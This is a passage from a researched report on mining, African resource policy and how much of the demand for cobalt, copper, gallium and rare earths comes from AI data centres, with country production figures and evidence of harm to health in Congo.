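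Companies have a practical reason to want the Church's goodwill. Bryan Harris, a consultant to mining firms in Latin America, told Biller and Winfield that parishes and dioceses often form the basis of local opposition to mines, so the pope's tone affects whether relations are hostile or friendly. The executives also asked the Church to act as a "critical observer and mediator" where mines cause conflict, according to the open letter from Iglesias y Minería and its allies. The signatories saw this as an attempt to use the Church's credibility, and asked Leo to meet the victims of mining too.

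The industry's main evidence of good faith is its published standards. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), whose members include BHP and Vale, has Mining Principles on environmental, social and governance performance. ICMM (2026) says members must back these up with site-level checks and public disclosure.

Buyers may struggle to tell the several such codes apart, so ICMM and three other industry bodies are merging theirs into a single standard. The World Gold Council's *CMSI Partners Announce the Final Public Consultation for the Consolidated Mining Standard* (2025) gave outsiders until 17 November 2025 to comment on the final draft. In May 2026 The Copper Mark, one of the four, was still looking for a consultant to test whether the documents were consistent and workable. Unions and civil society groups have objected that the new standard could threaten communities, workers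 and indigenous peoples, and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre lists their criticisms beside the industry's replies. A common standard would make mines easier to compare, but the industry would still have written it for itself.

### What African governments want

African governments begin their case with ownership of the resources. In 1962, when many African countries had just become independent and foreign companies still ran their mines, the UN General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. The 1981 African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights says that "all peoples" shall freely dispose of their wealth and resources. Governments usually take this to mean that the state decides, but a community that doesn't want a mine can read "peoples" as including itself.

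Heads of state set out how they wanted to use this ownership in the African Union's *Africa Mining Vision* (2009). The plan responds to the paradox of great mineral wealth alongside "pervasive poverty", in the words of a summary by the UN's economic commission for Africa (UNECA), also titled *Africa Mining Vision*. The 2009 plan forecast decades of strong demand for metals because China and India were industrialising. African governments wanted more from their minerals long before the AI boom, and would still want it if the boom ended.

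The 2009 plan followed two earlier policies that, according to its drafters, had failed. After independence, governments in Ghana, Guinea, Zambia and elsewhere took control of their mines. Politicians interfered in business decisions, the mines reinvested too little, and mineral prices fell. By the late 1980s much of the industry was in crisis, so governments sold the mines and cut taxes to attract foreign companies, generally at the World Bank's prompting. The companies came and exports rose, but the mines bought little from local firms and sold little to them. Under the plan, private companies would still do much of the mining, but on contracts that tie them to the rest of the economy.

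Local processing is the demand that follows most directly. Nigeria's president, Bola Tinubu, repeated it in a June 2026 speech that his mining minister delivered in Abuja, urging African countries to stop exporting raw materials and importing finished goods (Arise News, *Tinubu Urges Africa To Turn Resource Wealth Into Industrial Powerhouse*, 2026). *Mineral Beneficiation* (Akali, 2026) counts 14 African countries that have restricted exports of unprocessed critical minerals since 2023.

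Local processing is difficult because a smelter needs cheap, reliable electricity and a large, steady supply of ore, and many African countries cannot yet provide either. The African Union also blames the pricing policies of multinationals. A company with no local competitor may charge a nearby factory what the factory would pay to import the metal, so the factory saves nothing by being next to the mine. Fatima Denton of the United Nations University adds that African mining is short of specialised skills, and that owning a resource does not guarantee any benefit from it. Akali argues that wealthy countries support local processing in ways that serve their own interests, and that they have turned claims for climate justice into a business opportunity.

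The plan has made slow progress. *From Aspiration to Reality* (2017), an Oxfam briefing, found that eight years after the plan's adoption, few of the people who mattered in the mining sector knew much about it.

Cardinal Peter Turkson, the Ghanaian chancellor of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, is closer to these governments' position than Leo is. On 3 September 2026, he spoke in Abuja at the launch of a 1.5-megawatt solar project for Veritas University, a Catholic institution. *Catholic cardinal highlights technology’s role in transforming Africa’s resources* (John, 2026) quotes him as saying, "God created cotton; God did not create a vest." He said business turned the cotton into a vest and trees into furniture.

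Turkson was discussing sunlight and did not mention mining. But he treats raw materials as a gift that people should transform with technology, and business as the means of doing it, which is the main idea behind local processing. In Yaoundé, Leo mentioned raw materials only in connection with the devastation their pursuit had caused. The two views are compatible, though they suggest different priorities. Turkson also finds fault within Ghana. In a speech on the country's first National Day of Prayer and Thanksgiving, he warned that "greed will continue to rule our country" unless people changed, and the Daily Compass, a Catholic opinion site, noted that he did not blame foreign powers.

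### What the buyers want

Governments that import minerals worry most about refining. Many countries have ore, but a few, above all China, refine most of it into the pure materials that factories need. A government that controls the refineries can cut off its rivals' supply. The International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich importing countries, calls this concentration one of the most significant weaknesses in world supply chains in *Policy pathways* (2026).

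The remedy is to build refineries elsewhere, which is expensive. The agency estimates that these would cost between 20% and more than 150% more to build than refineries in today's leading countries, and 50% more to run. It argues that the final customer would hardly notice. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, so tripling their price would raise the car's cost by 0.1%. Tripling the price of battery minerals would add about 5% to the price of an electric car. The agency suggests treating the extra cost as an insurance premium that governments, companies and consumers could share.

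The agency uses this arithmetic to argue for security, but it also supports the case for cleaner mines. If buyers can absorb a tripled price, they can afford safer dams and better wages. Magnet makers, in the middle of the supply chain, would find this harder because rare earths account for about 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet. A magnet maker who paid triple for them would lose business to a cheaper rival unless car companies agreed to cover the difference or a law made everyone pay it.

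Public money could cover part of the cost of responsible mining. In *How Public Finance Can Help Scale Responsible Critical Mineral Supply*, Wang (2026) proposes grants, tax incentives and loan guarantees that reward mines with good environmental and social records. She points out that a bad record also costs the operator money through delayed permits, disrupted production and lawsuits.

Buyers and producers only partly agree about processing. Ahumada (2026), in *Chile’s Lithium Test*, describes billions of dollars in American financing commitments for critical minerals and agreements with a dozen partners, including Chile. He warns that a new mine won't relieve the refining bottleneck and that contracts won't hold without local consent, so he wants Washington to support processing in Chile. American business now accepts part of this argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Economic Impacts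 of Expanded Investment in Brazil’s Critical Minerals* (2026) argues for more processing in Brazil, in partnership with American and other foreign capital. An African minister might ask who would own the processing plant and whether it could sell to China.

Technology firms seldom buy ore themselves. Their claim that they can clean up their supply chains depends on smelters, because a few hundred smelters process the ore from thousands of mines. Apple, Google and Microsoft belong to the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body that arranges audits of smelters and refiners. One audit can cover the ore from many mines, but only if the smelter knows where its ore came from.

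### How ore is supposed to make a country richer

All four groups rely on much the same economic argument, that a country can sell its minerals and use the money to build an economy that no longer depends on selling them. The African Union gives the most detailed version and openly acknowledges how often this approach has failed.

| Gain | How it should work | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Export income | Ore earns foreign currency, which pays for machinery, medicine and fuel. | The government saves in good years, because prices swing. |
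| Taxes | The state takes a share of what the ore is worth above the cost of mining it, and spends it on schools, health and roads. | Officials know what the deposit is worth, collect the tax and invest it. |
| Jobs | Mines hire workers, and suppliers and processors hire many more. | Local firms have the skills and capital to win the contracts. |
| Infrastructure | The mine's railway and power line also serve farms and towns. | Other people may use them, and the government builds the connecting roads. |

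The taxes matter most in many countries, since a modern mine employs few people for the money it earns. They also depend on bargaining, and an investor who knows little about what is underground asks for low taxes to offset the high risk of finding nothing. If the deposit turns out to be rich, the government has sold it cheaply. The African Union therefore wants states to pay for geological surveys, to auction deposits whose value is already known, and to set tax rates that rise with profitability.

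A tax rate that rises with profit gives the state a larger share of the gain when prices rise. A hypothetical mine sells $100 million of copper a year at a cost of $80 million, so a 30% tax on its $20 million profit brings in $6 million. If the copper price rises by half, the profit reaches $70 million with no extra effort by the company. A flat 30% tax would then bring in $21 million. If the rate rose to 50% at that level of profit, the state would collect $35 million, and the company would still keep $35 million, compared with $14 million before.

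Export income can also do harm. When ore exports bring in a lot of foreign currency, the local currency rises in value. A cocoa farmer paid in dollars then gets less local currency for them, and farmers who sell food at home face cheaper imports. Farms and factories shrink, leaving the country with little other income when the ore runs out or its price falls. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the Netherlands' experience with natural gas.

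The African Union cites Finland, Sweden and the United States as countries that used natural resources to build industries, and Malaysia, Brazil and South Africa as more recent, partial successes. It concedes that Africa starts with more debt, more poverty and weaker infrastructure than the Nordic countries did, and it attributes most of the failures so far to weak governance. On this account, mining can pay for development, but the money won't do much good unless the state is fairly capable.

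### The record, from Botswana to Angola

Economists have argued for thirty years about whether natural resources hold countries back. Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found in 1995 that countries with large resource exports around 1970, relative to the size of their economies, grew more slowly over the next two decades. In 2006 Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found that countries with good institutions escaped the damage. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte then questioned the measure, because resource exports can make up a large share of an economy when its other industries have failed, perhaps for reasons unrelated to mining. When they used the estimated value of a country's resources instead, greater resource wealth was associated with faster growth. These results rule out the idea that resources always slow growth, but they can't be used to predict what will happen if a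 particular government opens a mine.

Botswana is the standard example of success. It was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, and prospectors found diamonds there a year later. The government took a half share in the main mining company, spent much of the revenue on schools, clinics and roads, and saved some of the rest. Income per person rose from less than $100 a year to more than $7,000, before adjusting for inflation. Few countries grew faster in the three decades after independence.

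Botswana met the conditions on taxes and saving, but it never diversified much beyond diamonds. They still provide about 30% of its output and 85% of its exports, according to Mining Weekly's *IMF recommends reforms as Botswana faces mining-induced fiscal pressure*. Persistent deficits also wore away the country's "once-substantial fiscal buffers", or savings, Meyer Cirkel writes in *Structural Reforms to Support Fiscal Consolidation*, a paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

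Then demand for Botswana's diamonds fell, partly because shoppers were buying stones grown in laboratories. Mining output dropped by an estimated 24% in 2024 (IMF, 2025), and a trade and income surplus turned into a deficit of 4.2% of GDP. The economy shrank by 2.8% that year and by 0.7% in 2025. *Botswana's economy shrinks 5.4% in fourth quarter, mainly due to mining* (Your Botswana) reports that the finance minister asked parliament to raise the legal limit on public debt from 40% to 60%, presumably of GDP. *IMF urges Botswana to rein in public spending* (Monnaatlala, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the IMF forecast growth of 3% for the year, which it considered too little to solve the country's problems unless Botswana relied less on minerals.

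Despite the slump, the people of Botswana are still far richer than they were in 1966, and the rest of the economy kept growing in 2024 while mining collapsed. But the slump does count against the last step of the argument, that mining can pay for the industries that replace it. Botswana had a well-run government, one of the world's best diamond deposits and more than fifty years, and it didn't manage to replace mining. Cobalt producers face a similar risk, since battery makers have already moved much of their production to cobalt-free designs.

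Angola, where Leo denounced the "logic of extractivism", has fared much worse than Botswana. The comparison is rough, because Angola's main resource is oil and its civil war lasted until 2002. The economy grew by more than 10% a year from 2004 to 2008, as oil production and prices rose. Oil prices crashed in 2014, and the economy then shrank every year from 2016 to 2020. A household survey in 2018 and 2019 found about 41% of Angolans below the national poverty line. Botswana's figure a few years earlier was about 16%, though each country sets its own line.

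Angola also shows why timing makes reform difficult. The IMF (2026) found that good external conditions had helped the country's finances and its non-oil economy, but had slowed the reforms needed to make it less dependent on oil. Governments feel little pressure to diversify until a slump, when they no longer have the money to do it. Botswana was in this position in June 2026, when its central bank governor, Lesego Moseki, said that structural transformation "cannot be postponed until conditions improve", according to Xinhua's *Botswana central bank governor urges structural reforms to diversify economy* (2026).

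### Where they part from the pope

Leo and the supporters of mining largely agree on general principles. Goldfajn's conditions overlap with the concerns Leo raised in Malabo about local communities, labour and the environment, and the mining executives told him they agreed with his message. African governments are closer still to his position. They complain that foreigners carry off the ore and leave little behind, which is nearly the same as his complaint about extractivism.

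Leo and the four groups disagree about how much to mine. All four groups expect production to grow and want it to, whereas Leo asks for moderation and thinks adopting AI more slowly can sometimes be the responsible choice. A finance minister in a country with few exports besides minerals would find that hard to accept, particularly from people who already have the devices.

Banks and governments also judge success differently from Leo. They look mainly at national figures such as growth, exports and jobs, while he starts with the most vulnerable. A mine that pays for schools across a country may still ruin the village beside it. Botswana's growth figures would not refute that complaint, because a national average can hide the harm to one village.

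Several disputed points follow, most of which turn on evidence:

- How much of the new demand for minerals comes from AI, and how much from electric cars, power grids and weapons?
- Do people who live near a mine end up better off, or does the gain go elsewhere?
- Do minerals cause wars, or help to pay for wars that have other causes?
- When mining money disappears, who takes it: officials at home, foreign companies, or both together?
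- Can audits, export bans or the sale of mining shares improve conditions without costing miners their living?
- May a community refuse a mine that its own government wants?

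## How much of the demand for these minerals comes from AI

AFP wrote, in a report that Channels TV ran, that the AI boom relies largely on cobalt. This could mean that nobody can build an AI data centre without cobalt, or that AI companies buy much of the cobalt mined. A factory may need a gram of some metal to run and still cause almost no mining, while carmakers who could switch to another battery may buy a large part of the world's supply. The pope was complaining about devastation, which depends on how many tonnes people mine.

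### From the chip to the backup battery

Most of the computing in an AI data centre happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU is a piece of very pure silicon with billions of tiny switches joined by copper wires. Chipmakers coat some of these wires with a few nanometres of cobalt.

Some of the circuit board's capacitors, which supply extra current when the chip suddenly draws more, contain tantalum from coltan. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, lists tantalum among the materials in an ordinary server, but warns that there is little data on data centres built for AI.

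Data centres use rare earths mainly in the magnets of hard disks and cooling fans, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). AI data centres may need fewer of these magnets per unit of computing than older data centres. Their fastest storage has no spinning disks, and operators increasingly cool the densest racks with liquid instead of air, though the pumps also need motors.

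Gallium is used in power supplies. The grid delivers alternating current at high voltage, but a chip needs direct current at about one volt, so the electricity passes through several converters. Converters made with gallium nitride waste less of it as heat. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) calls them critical for lowering the voltage for racks and chips.

Copper is in almost everything, including the power cables, the switchgear, the network cables and the pipes and plates that carry heat away. Batteries keep the computers running for a few minutes after a power cut, until generators start. Older data centres often have lead-acid batteries, and newer ones lithium-ion. Some lithium-ion batteries contain cobalt in the positive electrode, but lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries contain none. The IEA describes LFP as by far the most common lithium-ion type for stationary storage.

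Data centres contain some cobalt, and AFP was not the only source to mention it. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review article, lists Congolese cobalt first among the raw materials for AI hardware, but the list does not show how much is used.

### What a laboratory found in one GPU

*From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) measures the amounts of various elements in the Nvidia A100, a GPU released in 2020 that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. The researchers took broken units supplied by cloud companies and separated the heatsink, circuit board, power components and main chip. They had each part ground to powder, heated to remove the plastic and dissolved in acid. A laboratory then sprayed the solution into a very hot plasma, where each element gives off light at its own wavelengths. The brightness of that light shows how much of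 the element is present.

The laboratory detected 32 elements in about 1.5 kilograms of material. Copper accounted for 1,374 grams, nearly all of it in the heatsink, the block of metal that draws heat away from the chip. The material also contained 45 grams of iron, 20 of tin, 13 of silicon and 11 of nickel. The cobalt weighed 0.0165 grams, less than the gold.

In a data centre with 100,000 of these GPUs, the GPUs alone would therefore contain about 137 tonnes of copper and less than two kilograms of cobalt. An electric car with a 60-kilowatt-hour battery that uses 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour contains 12 kilograms of cobalt, as much as roughly 700,000 A100s.

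Falk and colleagues also estimate that training GPT-4 used up the equivalent of about 5,000 A100s, each running for a year, and with them seven tonnes of toxic material. Almost all of that material is copper, which they count as toxic, and about 83 grams of it is cobalt.

These figures are too low for AI as a whole because they leave out the rest of the server, the network, the cooling and the building, as well as metal lost in refining and manufacturing. The results also include no rare earths, tantalum or gallium. The lack of rare earths is unsurprising, since the module has no fan or disk. The lack of tantalum and gallium is harder to explain, because the laboratory used one of its three acid treatments partly to detect them. The amounts may have been too small to measure.

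For cobalt, however, the omissions would have to be enormous to make AI a large source of demand. Suppose the rest of the data centre, apart from the batteries, held a thousand times as much cobalt per GPU as the GPU itself. If companies installed ten million GPUs in a year, they would need about 165 tonnes of cobalt, or 0.06% of what the world mined in 2025.

### Data centres' share of the market

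The IEA has estimated the minerals that new data-centre capacity will need in 2030, and compared them with the whole world's demand in 2024.

| Mineral | Main uses in a data centre | Need in 2030 as a share of world demand in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Cables, switchgear, cooling | Up to 2% |
| Silicon | Chips | Up to 2% |
| Rare earths | Magnets in fans and hard disks | Over 3% |
| Gallium | Power converters | 11% |
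| Tantalum | Capacitors | No estimate |
| Cobalt | Traces in chips, some backup batteries | No estimate |

The percentages are the top of the IEA's ranges, and the agency says it lacks detailed data on what goes into different types of data centre. The figures may cover all data centres or only those for AI, because the text refers to data centres in general but a note under the chart refers to AI data centres. If they cover all data centres, AI's share is smaller than these percentages.

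The IEA made these estimates in April 2025. A year later, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. It said this was close to its earlier projection, so the electricity forecast behind the mineral estimates still roughly holds. The executive summary of the IEA's latest minerals report, *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, gives no new percentages for AI, but it names gallium, germanium, indium and antimony as minerals that will matter more as AI, robotics and semiconductors advance. The same passage lists cobalt among the minerals needed for aerospace and defence.

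The IEA's copper estimate of 512,000 tonnes a year is consistent with figures from another source. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, puts the copper in a data centre at 27 to 66 tonnes per megawatt. The IEA's forecast implies that data centres' average load will grow by about 53 gigawatts over five years, or nearly 11 gigawatts a year. That growth would take between 290,000 and 700,000 tonnes of copper a year, and the IEA's estimate is near the middle of that range. World demand is about 28 million tonnes a year.

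Other industries use far more of these minerals. The energy sector, which the IEA counts as including electric cars, power grids, wind turbines and solar panels, caused about 75% of the growth in demand for the main energy minerals in 2025. A large offshore wind turbine can contain several tonnes of rare-earth magnets and an electric car's motor a kilogram or two, while a hard disk needs only a few grams. Yet even electric cars accounted for only 4% of the critical mineral ore that miners extracted in 2024, or around 320 million of 8 billion tonnes, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

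### Who buys the cobalt

The best figures for cobalt come from the Cobalt Institute, an industry body that promotes its use. Its *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026), prepared by the consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, puts world demand in 2025 at 276,000 tonnes. Electric vehicles used 113,000 tonnes, about two-fifths of the total, and phones, laptops and other portable electronics used 93,000, about a third. Another 20,000 tonnes went into superalloys, the heat-resistant metals in jet engines and gas turbines. Military uses, which overlap with the other categories, came to an estimated 6,800 tonnes. The report's summary of demand does not mention data centres.

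Electric cars also account for most of the expected growth in cobalt demand. The Cobalt Institute's *Biannual Cobalt Market report H1 2026* (2026) forecasts that total demand will rise by 8% in 2026, or about 22,000 tonnes, and that electric vehicles will need 14,900 tonnes more. The IEA has lowered its long-term expectations for cobalt because carmakers are quickly switching to LFP batteries. Analysts at S&P Global gave the same reason in June 2026 for expecting weak demand in Europe.

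Cobalt became much more expensive during the AI boom mainly because the Congolese government restricted exports, not because AI companies were buying it up. The government banned cobalt exports on 22 February 2025 to raise a very low price, and later replaced the ban with quotas. The IEA attributes most of a 130% price rise between January 2025 and April 2026 to these restrictions.

The ban was also a rough test of AFP's claim. Congo exported no cobalt from the start of the ban until 2026, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The test isn't conclusive, because buyers had stockpiles and electric-car production also grew. But when the IEA listed what AI companies were scrambling for, it named electricity, grid connections, factory capacity, chips and capital, and did not include cobalt.

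### The battery sum

Since the chips contain so little cobalt, AFP's claim depends on how much the backup batteries use. A rough calculation gives an upper limit on that amount.

The IEA projects that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, an average load of 108 gigawatts, or roughly 100. If every data centre had enough batteries to run for five minutes, the batteries would have to hold about 8.3 gigawatt-hours (100 gigawatts × 1/12 hour). At 0.2 kilograms of cobalt per kilowatt-hour, they would contain about 1,700 tonnes of cobalt.

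The world mined 270,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, and the backup batteries would need about 0.6% of that. Operators would replace the batteries perhaps every ten years, so demand would average 170 tonnes a year. Armed forces use about 40 times as much.

The five minutes and the 0.2 kilograms are assumptions, but the second can be checked. Electric vehicles and portable electronics used 206,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2025, and the IEA puts world battery demand that year at a little over 1.5 terawatt-hours, so the average was just under 0.14 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Many of those batteries contained no cobalt, so the rest must have averaged more, and 0.2 is reasonable. Doubling both assumptions would raise the total to 6,700 tonnes, still only 2.5% of a year's output.

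A better objection is that data centres now use batteries to smooth out swings in their power draw, as well as to cover power cuts. Thousands of GPUs working in step can change a data centre's draw by tens of megawatts in less than a second. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. It doesn't say how long the batteries could run, so suppose they could supply the full 25 gigawatts for four hours, a common duration for grid batteries.

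| Case | Storage | Cobalt at 0.2 kg per kWh | Share of 2025 mine output | Cobalt with LFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 GW for five minutes | 8.3 GWh | 1,700 tonnes | 0.6% | None |
| 25 GW for four hours | 100 GWh | 20,000 tonnes | 7% | None |

Twenty thousand tonnes of cobalt is a lot, even over five years, but operators would use any of it only if they chose a more expensive battery than LFP, which already dominates stationary storage. The amount of cobalt in these batteries depends much more on their chemistry than on the number of data centres. Operators who choose LFP avoid cobalt but depend on China, which has around 99% of the world's capacity to make LFP batteries.

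### Why small shares may still count

People who blame AI for mining can reply that AI's share of demand is growing quickly. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030. GPUs also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, and replacing them takes more metal. Falk and colleagues calculate that keeping a GPU for three years instead of one would cut the number needed by two-thirds.

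The IEA's percentages already allow for growth up to 2030, but they could be too low. If the true need were three times as large, new data centres would take about 6% of 2024's copper, 10% of its rare earths and a third of its gallium. Better designs may reduce the need. Doubling the voltage halves the current required to deliver the same power. Heat losses rise with the square of the current, so a cable with a quarter of the cross-section can carry that power with the same loss. The IEA expects many AI data centres to move from 400 to 800 volts, partly for this reason.

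Another reply is that a small buyer can disrupt a small market, which is a good argument in the case of gallium. When copper becomes expensive, mining companies dig more and scrap dealers collect more. Gallium producers cannot do the same, because they recover the metal while processing aluminium and zinc, and they will not make more aluminium just to get a little more gallium. China refines 99% of the supply and restricts exports, so gallium now costs about five times as much in Europe as in China. A new group of customers who want another 11% will make the shortage worse.

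Cobalt is a by-product too, which creates an indirect link with AI that AFP did not mention. A Congolese mine typically yields ten tonnes of copper for each tonne of cobalt. Data centres need copper, and high copper prices keep those mines running regardless of demand for cobalt. The IEA says new copper projects, particularly in Congo and Zambia, have helped to reduce the world shortage it expects in 2035 from about 30% of demand to 25%. A data centre's cables may therefore be more closely linked to Congolese mining than its batteries are, though data centres still account for only about 2% of copper demand.

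AI also needs minerals for the power stations and lines that supply its data centres. Latitude Media's *The risks of the AI energy supply chain overlap* describes AI companies, renewable-energy developers and carmakers competing for the same copper. The IEA's percentages cover the data centres themselves, so they probably exclude most of this demand. As a rough guide, data centres will use about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, but their share of new power lines is probably larger because their demand is growing faster than most.

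Some of the new power will come from gas turbines, whose hottest parts can be made of superalloys containing cobalt. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, partly because of data centres. But all superalloys use only 7% of the world's cobalt, and the Cobalt Institute attributes the recent growth mainly to aircraft and defence.

Phones and laptops could matter more. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that running one AI service for a year takes as much metal and mineral as making 5,659 smartphones, almost entirely because of users' devices and web servers. People mostly own those devices for other reasons, so how much of the metal to attribute to AI is debatable. But if people replaced their devices sooner to get new AI features, demand for cobalt would rise. A 1% rise in portable electronics would take about 930 extra tonnes a year, more than half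 the one-time amount needed for all the backup batteries in the five-minute example.

So far the AI boom may be slightly reducing demand for cobalt, if people are putting off buying phones because memory costs more. AI chips need so much high-bandwidth memory that there is a shortage, which the IEA expects to last at least until the end of 2027. *Cobalt Market in 2026*, by the Chinese metals-price service SMM, reports that soaring memory prices are hurting demand for consumer electronics.

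### The claim that survives

AFP's sentence is wrong about cobalt in both senses, because AI companies buy very little of it and can avoid it in batteries, the only place where they might use much. AI data centres are a significant and growing market for gallium, and a small but growing one for copper and rare earths.

The pope's own words in Yaoundé are better supported, because he blamed the "digital revolution" and did not single out AI. Portable electronics use a third of the world's cobalt, so digital technology does add to demand for it. The link he drew in *Magnifica Humanitas* between AI and children's work on rare earths has less support. The IEA estimates that even in 2030, new data centres will need rare earths equal to only about 3% of what the world used in 2024.

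Someone worried about cobalt mining would do more to reduce demand for cobalt by keeping a phone for another year than by giving up chatbots.

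## What mining does to people and land, and where

AFP wrote that Africa often suffers harm from mining. Whether that is right depends on the mineral. Africa mines most of the world's cobalt and tantalum and nearly a fifth of its copper, but only about 1% of its rare earths, the one group of minerals Leo named in Yaoundé.

### Who digs and who refines

The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates each country's output every year. The 2025 figures come from four of its specialists: Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026), Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026), Friedline's *Tantalum* (2026) and Flanagan's *Copper* (2026). Only *Copper* gives refinery output by country. The refining shares for cobalt and rare earths are IEA figures reported in BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a Bank of Finland bulletin.

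| Mineral | Main mining countries, 2025 | Africa's share of mining | Main refining countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths | China 69%, United States 13%, Australia 7%, Myanmar 6% | 1% | China 84% (magnet metals only) |
| Cobalt | Congo 73%, Indonesia 14% | About 75% | China 76% |
| Tantalum | Congo 52%, Rwanda 16%, Nigeria 16% | 85% | No world figures |
| Copper | Chile 23%, Congo 14%, Peru 12% | At least 18% | China 48%, Congo 10% |

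AFP's claim that Congo supplied more than three-quarters of the world's cobalt in 2024 is accurate to within about a percentage point. The share was just under 75% in Ewing's revised figures and 75.9% according to IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute.

Congo exports most of its cobalt half-processed, and refineries in China finish processing it. Only one plant in Congo reportedly makes refined cobalt metal, and the Chinese company that owns it started production in October 2025, according to the USGS. By contrast, Congo mined 3.2 million tonnes of copper in 2025 and refined 2.8 million. It therefore already has much of the local processing that African governments want, along with the acid and waste that come with it.

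The damage depends on how much a country digs up, which may differ from how much it sells. Congo's cobalt shipments fell by almost 80% in 2025, to 44,500 tonnes, because of the government's ban and quotas, according to *Congo copper exports up 10% last year as boom extends*. But Ewing estimates that the mines produced slightly more cobalt than in 2024, so people living beside them got no relief from the dust.

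China's share of rare-earth mining is less certain than the table suggests. The IEA puts it at 59%, ten points below the USGS figure. The USGS originally labelled its 2024 figure for China a production quota that left out undocumented mining, but removed that label in March 2026 (USGS, *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026*, 2026). By either estimate, China mines more than fifty times as much as all of Africa.

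### Africa's rare-earth projects

Madagascar and Nigeria together produced about 4,200 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, and the rest of Africa produced little or nothing. *Legal Considerations for Rare Earth Projects in Africa* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that no African project had reached large-scale production by August 2026.

The most advanced new mine is Kangankunde in Malawi. Its Australian owner, Lindian Resources, set off the first production blast around the start of July 2026, breaking up 13,100 tonnes of rock, according to allAfrica's *Malawi* (2026). By the end of November the company had finished installing the machinery in its processing plant, according to Mishra's *Lindian completes mechanical works at Kangankunde beneficiation plant* (2026). It was aiming for its first output by the end of the year. The owners of Steenkampskraal in South Africa have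 opened a plant and hope to export their first concentrate before January, according to McClelland's *South African rare earth mine targets first exports* (2026).

Other projects are further behind. Pensana, a London-listed company, is building the $250 million Longonjo mine in Angola, which should start producing in 2027 (Bulbulia, 2026, *Pensana continues to progress Longonjo mine construction*). McKay (2026) reports in *Rainbow Rare Earths paves way for SA mine in offtake deal* that the developer at Phalaborwa in South Africa was still working on a preliminary feasibility study in September.

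Clyde & Co thinks up to eight African projects could be running by the late 2020s and could supply 7–10% of the world's rare earths. That may be optimistic. An American government lender has committed $62.8 million to projects in Malawi, Angola, Madagascar and South Africa, but private investors are holding back, partly because they fear China could push prices down (Miningmx's *US backs African rare earths as private capital stays away* (2026)). Across all critical minerals, the number of planned projects in Africa has grown 36% since early 2025, but there has been little new production (McClelland's *Africa critical-minerals pipeline surges as output lags* (2026)).

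If Leo meant the 17 rare-earth elements, his remark about devastation in Africa is better read as a warning about these projects than as a description of what mining them has done there. If he meant minerals more loosely, he could point to plenty of damage that mining had already caused.

### How a mine does damage

Even rich ore is mostly waste. Ore containing 3% copper, a high share by world standards, leaves more than 30 tonnes of residue for each tonne of copper. Workers grind the ore to powder, take out the metal and pump the wet remains, called tailings, into a pond behind a dam. Companies often build the dam out of tailings too. If water soaks into the dam wall and cannot drain away, the grains can suddenly stop holding together and the dam can flow downhill like a liquid, as it did at Brumadinho.

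Tailings can also poison water without a dam breaking. Many copper and cobalt ores contain sulphides, which react with air and rain to form sulphuric acid. The acid dissolves metals in the rock and carries them into streams, sometimes for decades after the mine closes. Processing plants add more acid to extract the metal. They use so much that when war in the Middle East disrupted sulphur supplies in 2026, acid became a bigger cost than energy for producers of some critical minerals, according to the IEA.

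Trucks on dirt roads and people breaking ore by hand raise dust that spreads the same metals through the air. Small children take in the most metal for their size, because they play on the ground and put their fingers in their mouths.

Producing rare earths can also leave radioactive waste. Monazite, one of the main rare earth minerals, contains radioactive thorium. Extracting the rare earths leaves the thorium in the plant's residue, which somebody has to guard for far longer than the mine lasts. Clyde & Co says these projects face extra environmental scrutiny because of their radioactive by-products, tailings and water use. Lindian says its monazite is free of the harmful elements that complicate processing elsewhere.

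Many African projects plan to export concentrate, so much of the thorium would leave with it. An African government that gets a separation plant will also have to store the refining waste. Most of the world's rare-earth refining waste builds up in China, because most refining happens there. China's share of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% because the United States and Malaysia refined more, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security*.

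Artisanal miners face the more immediate danger of collapse, because they dig narrow shafts and tunnels with little or nothing to hold up the roof. Rain loosens the soil, and neighbouring teams may tunnel into each other's walls. Congolese law limits artisanal pits to a depth of 30 metres, but miners following a rich seam often dig deeper.

### Measuring the harm in Congo

In 2014 a resident of Kasulo, a neighbourhood in the Congolese city of Kolwezi, found cobalt ore under his house. His neighbours started digging too, and soon there were mine shafts among the homes. *Sustainability of artisanal mining of cobalt in DR Congo* (Banza Lubaba Nkulu et al., *Nature Sustainability*, 2018) compared blood and urine samples from 72 people in Kasulo, 32 of them children, with samples from a similar group in a nearby neighbourhood without a mine.

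The Kasulo residents had much more cobalt in their bodies. The difference was largest among children, who had about ten times as much in their urine as children in the other neighbourhood and showed more signs of DNA damage.

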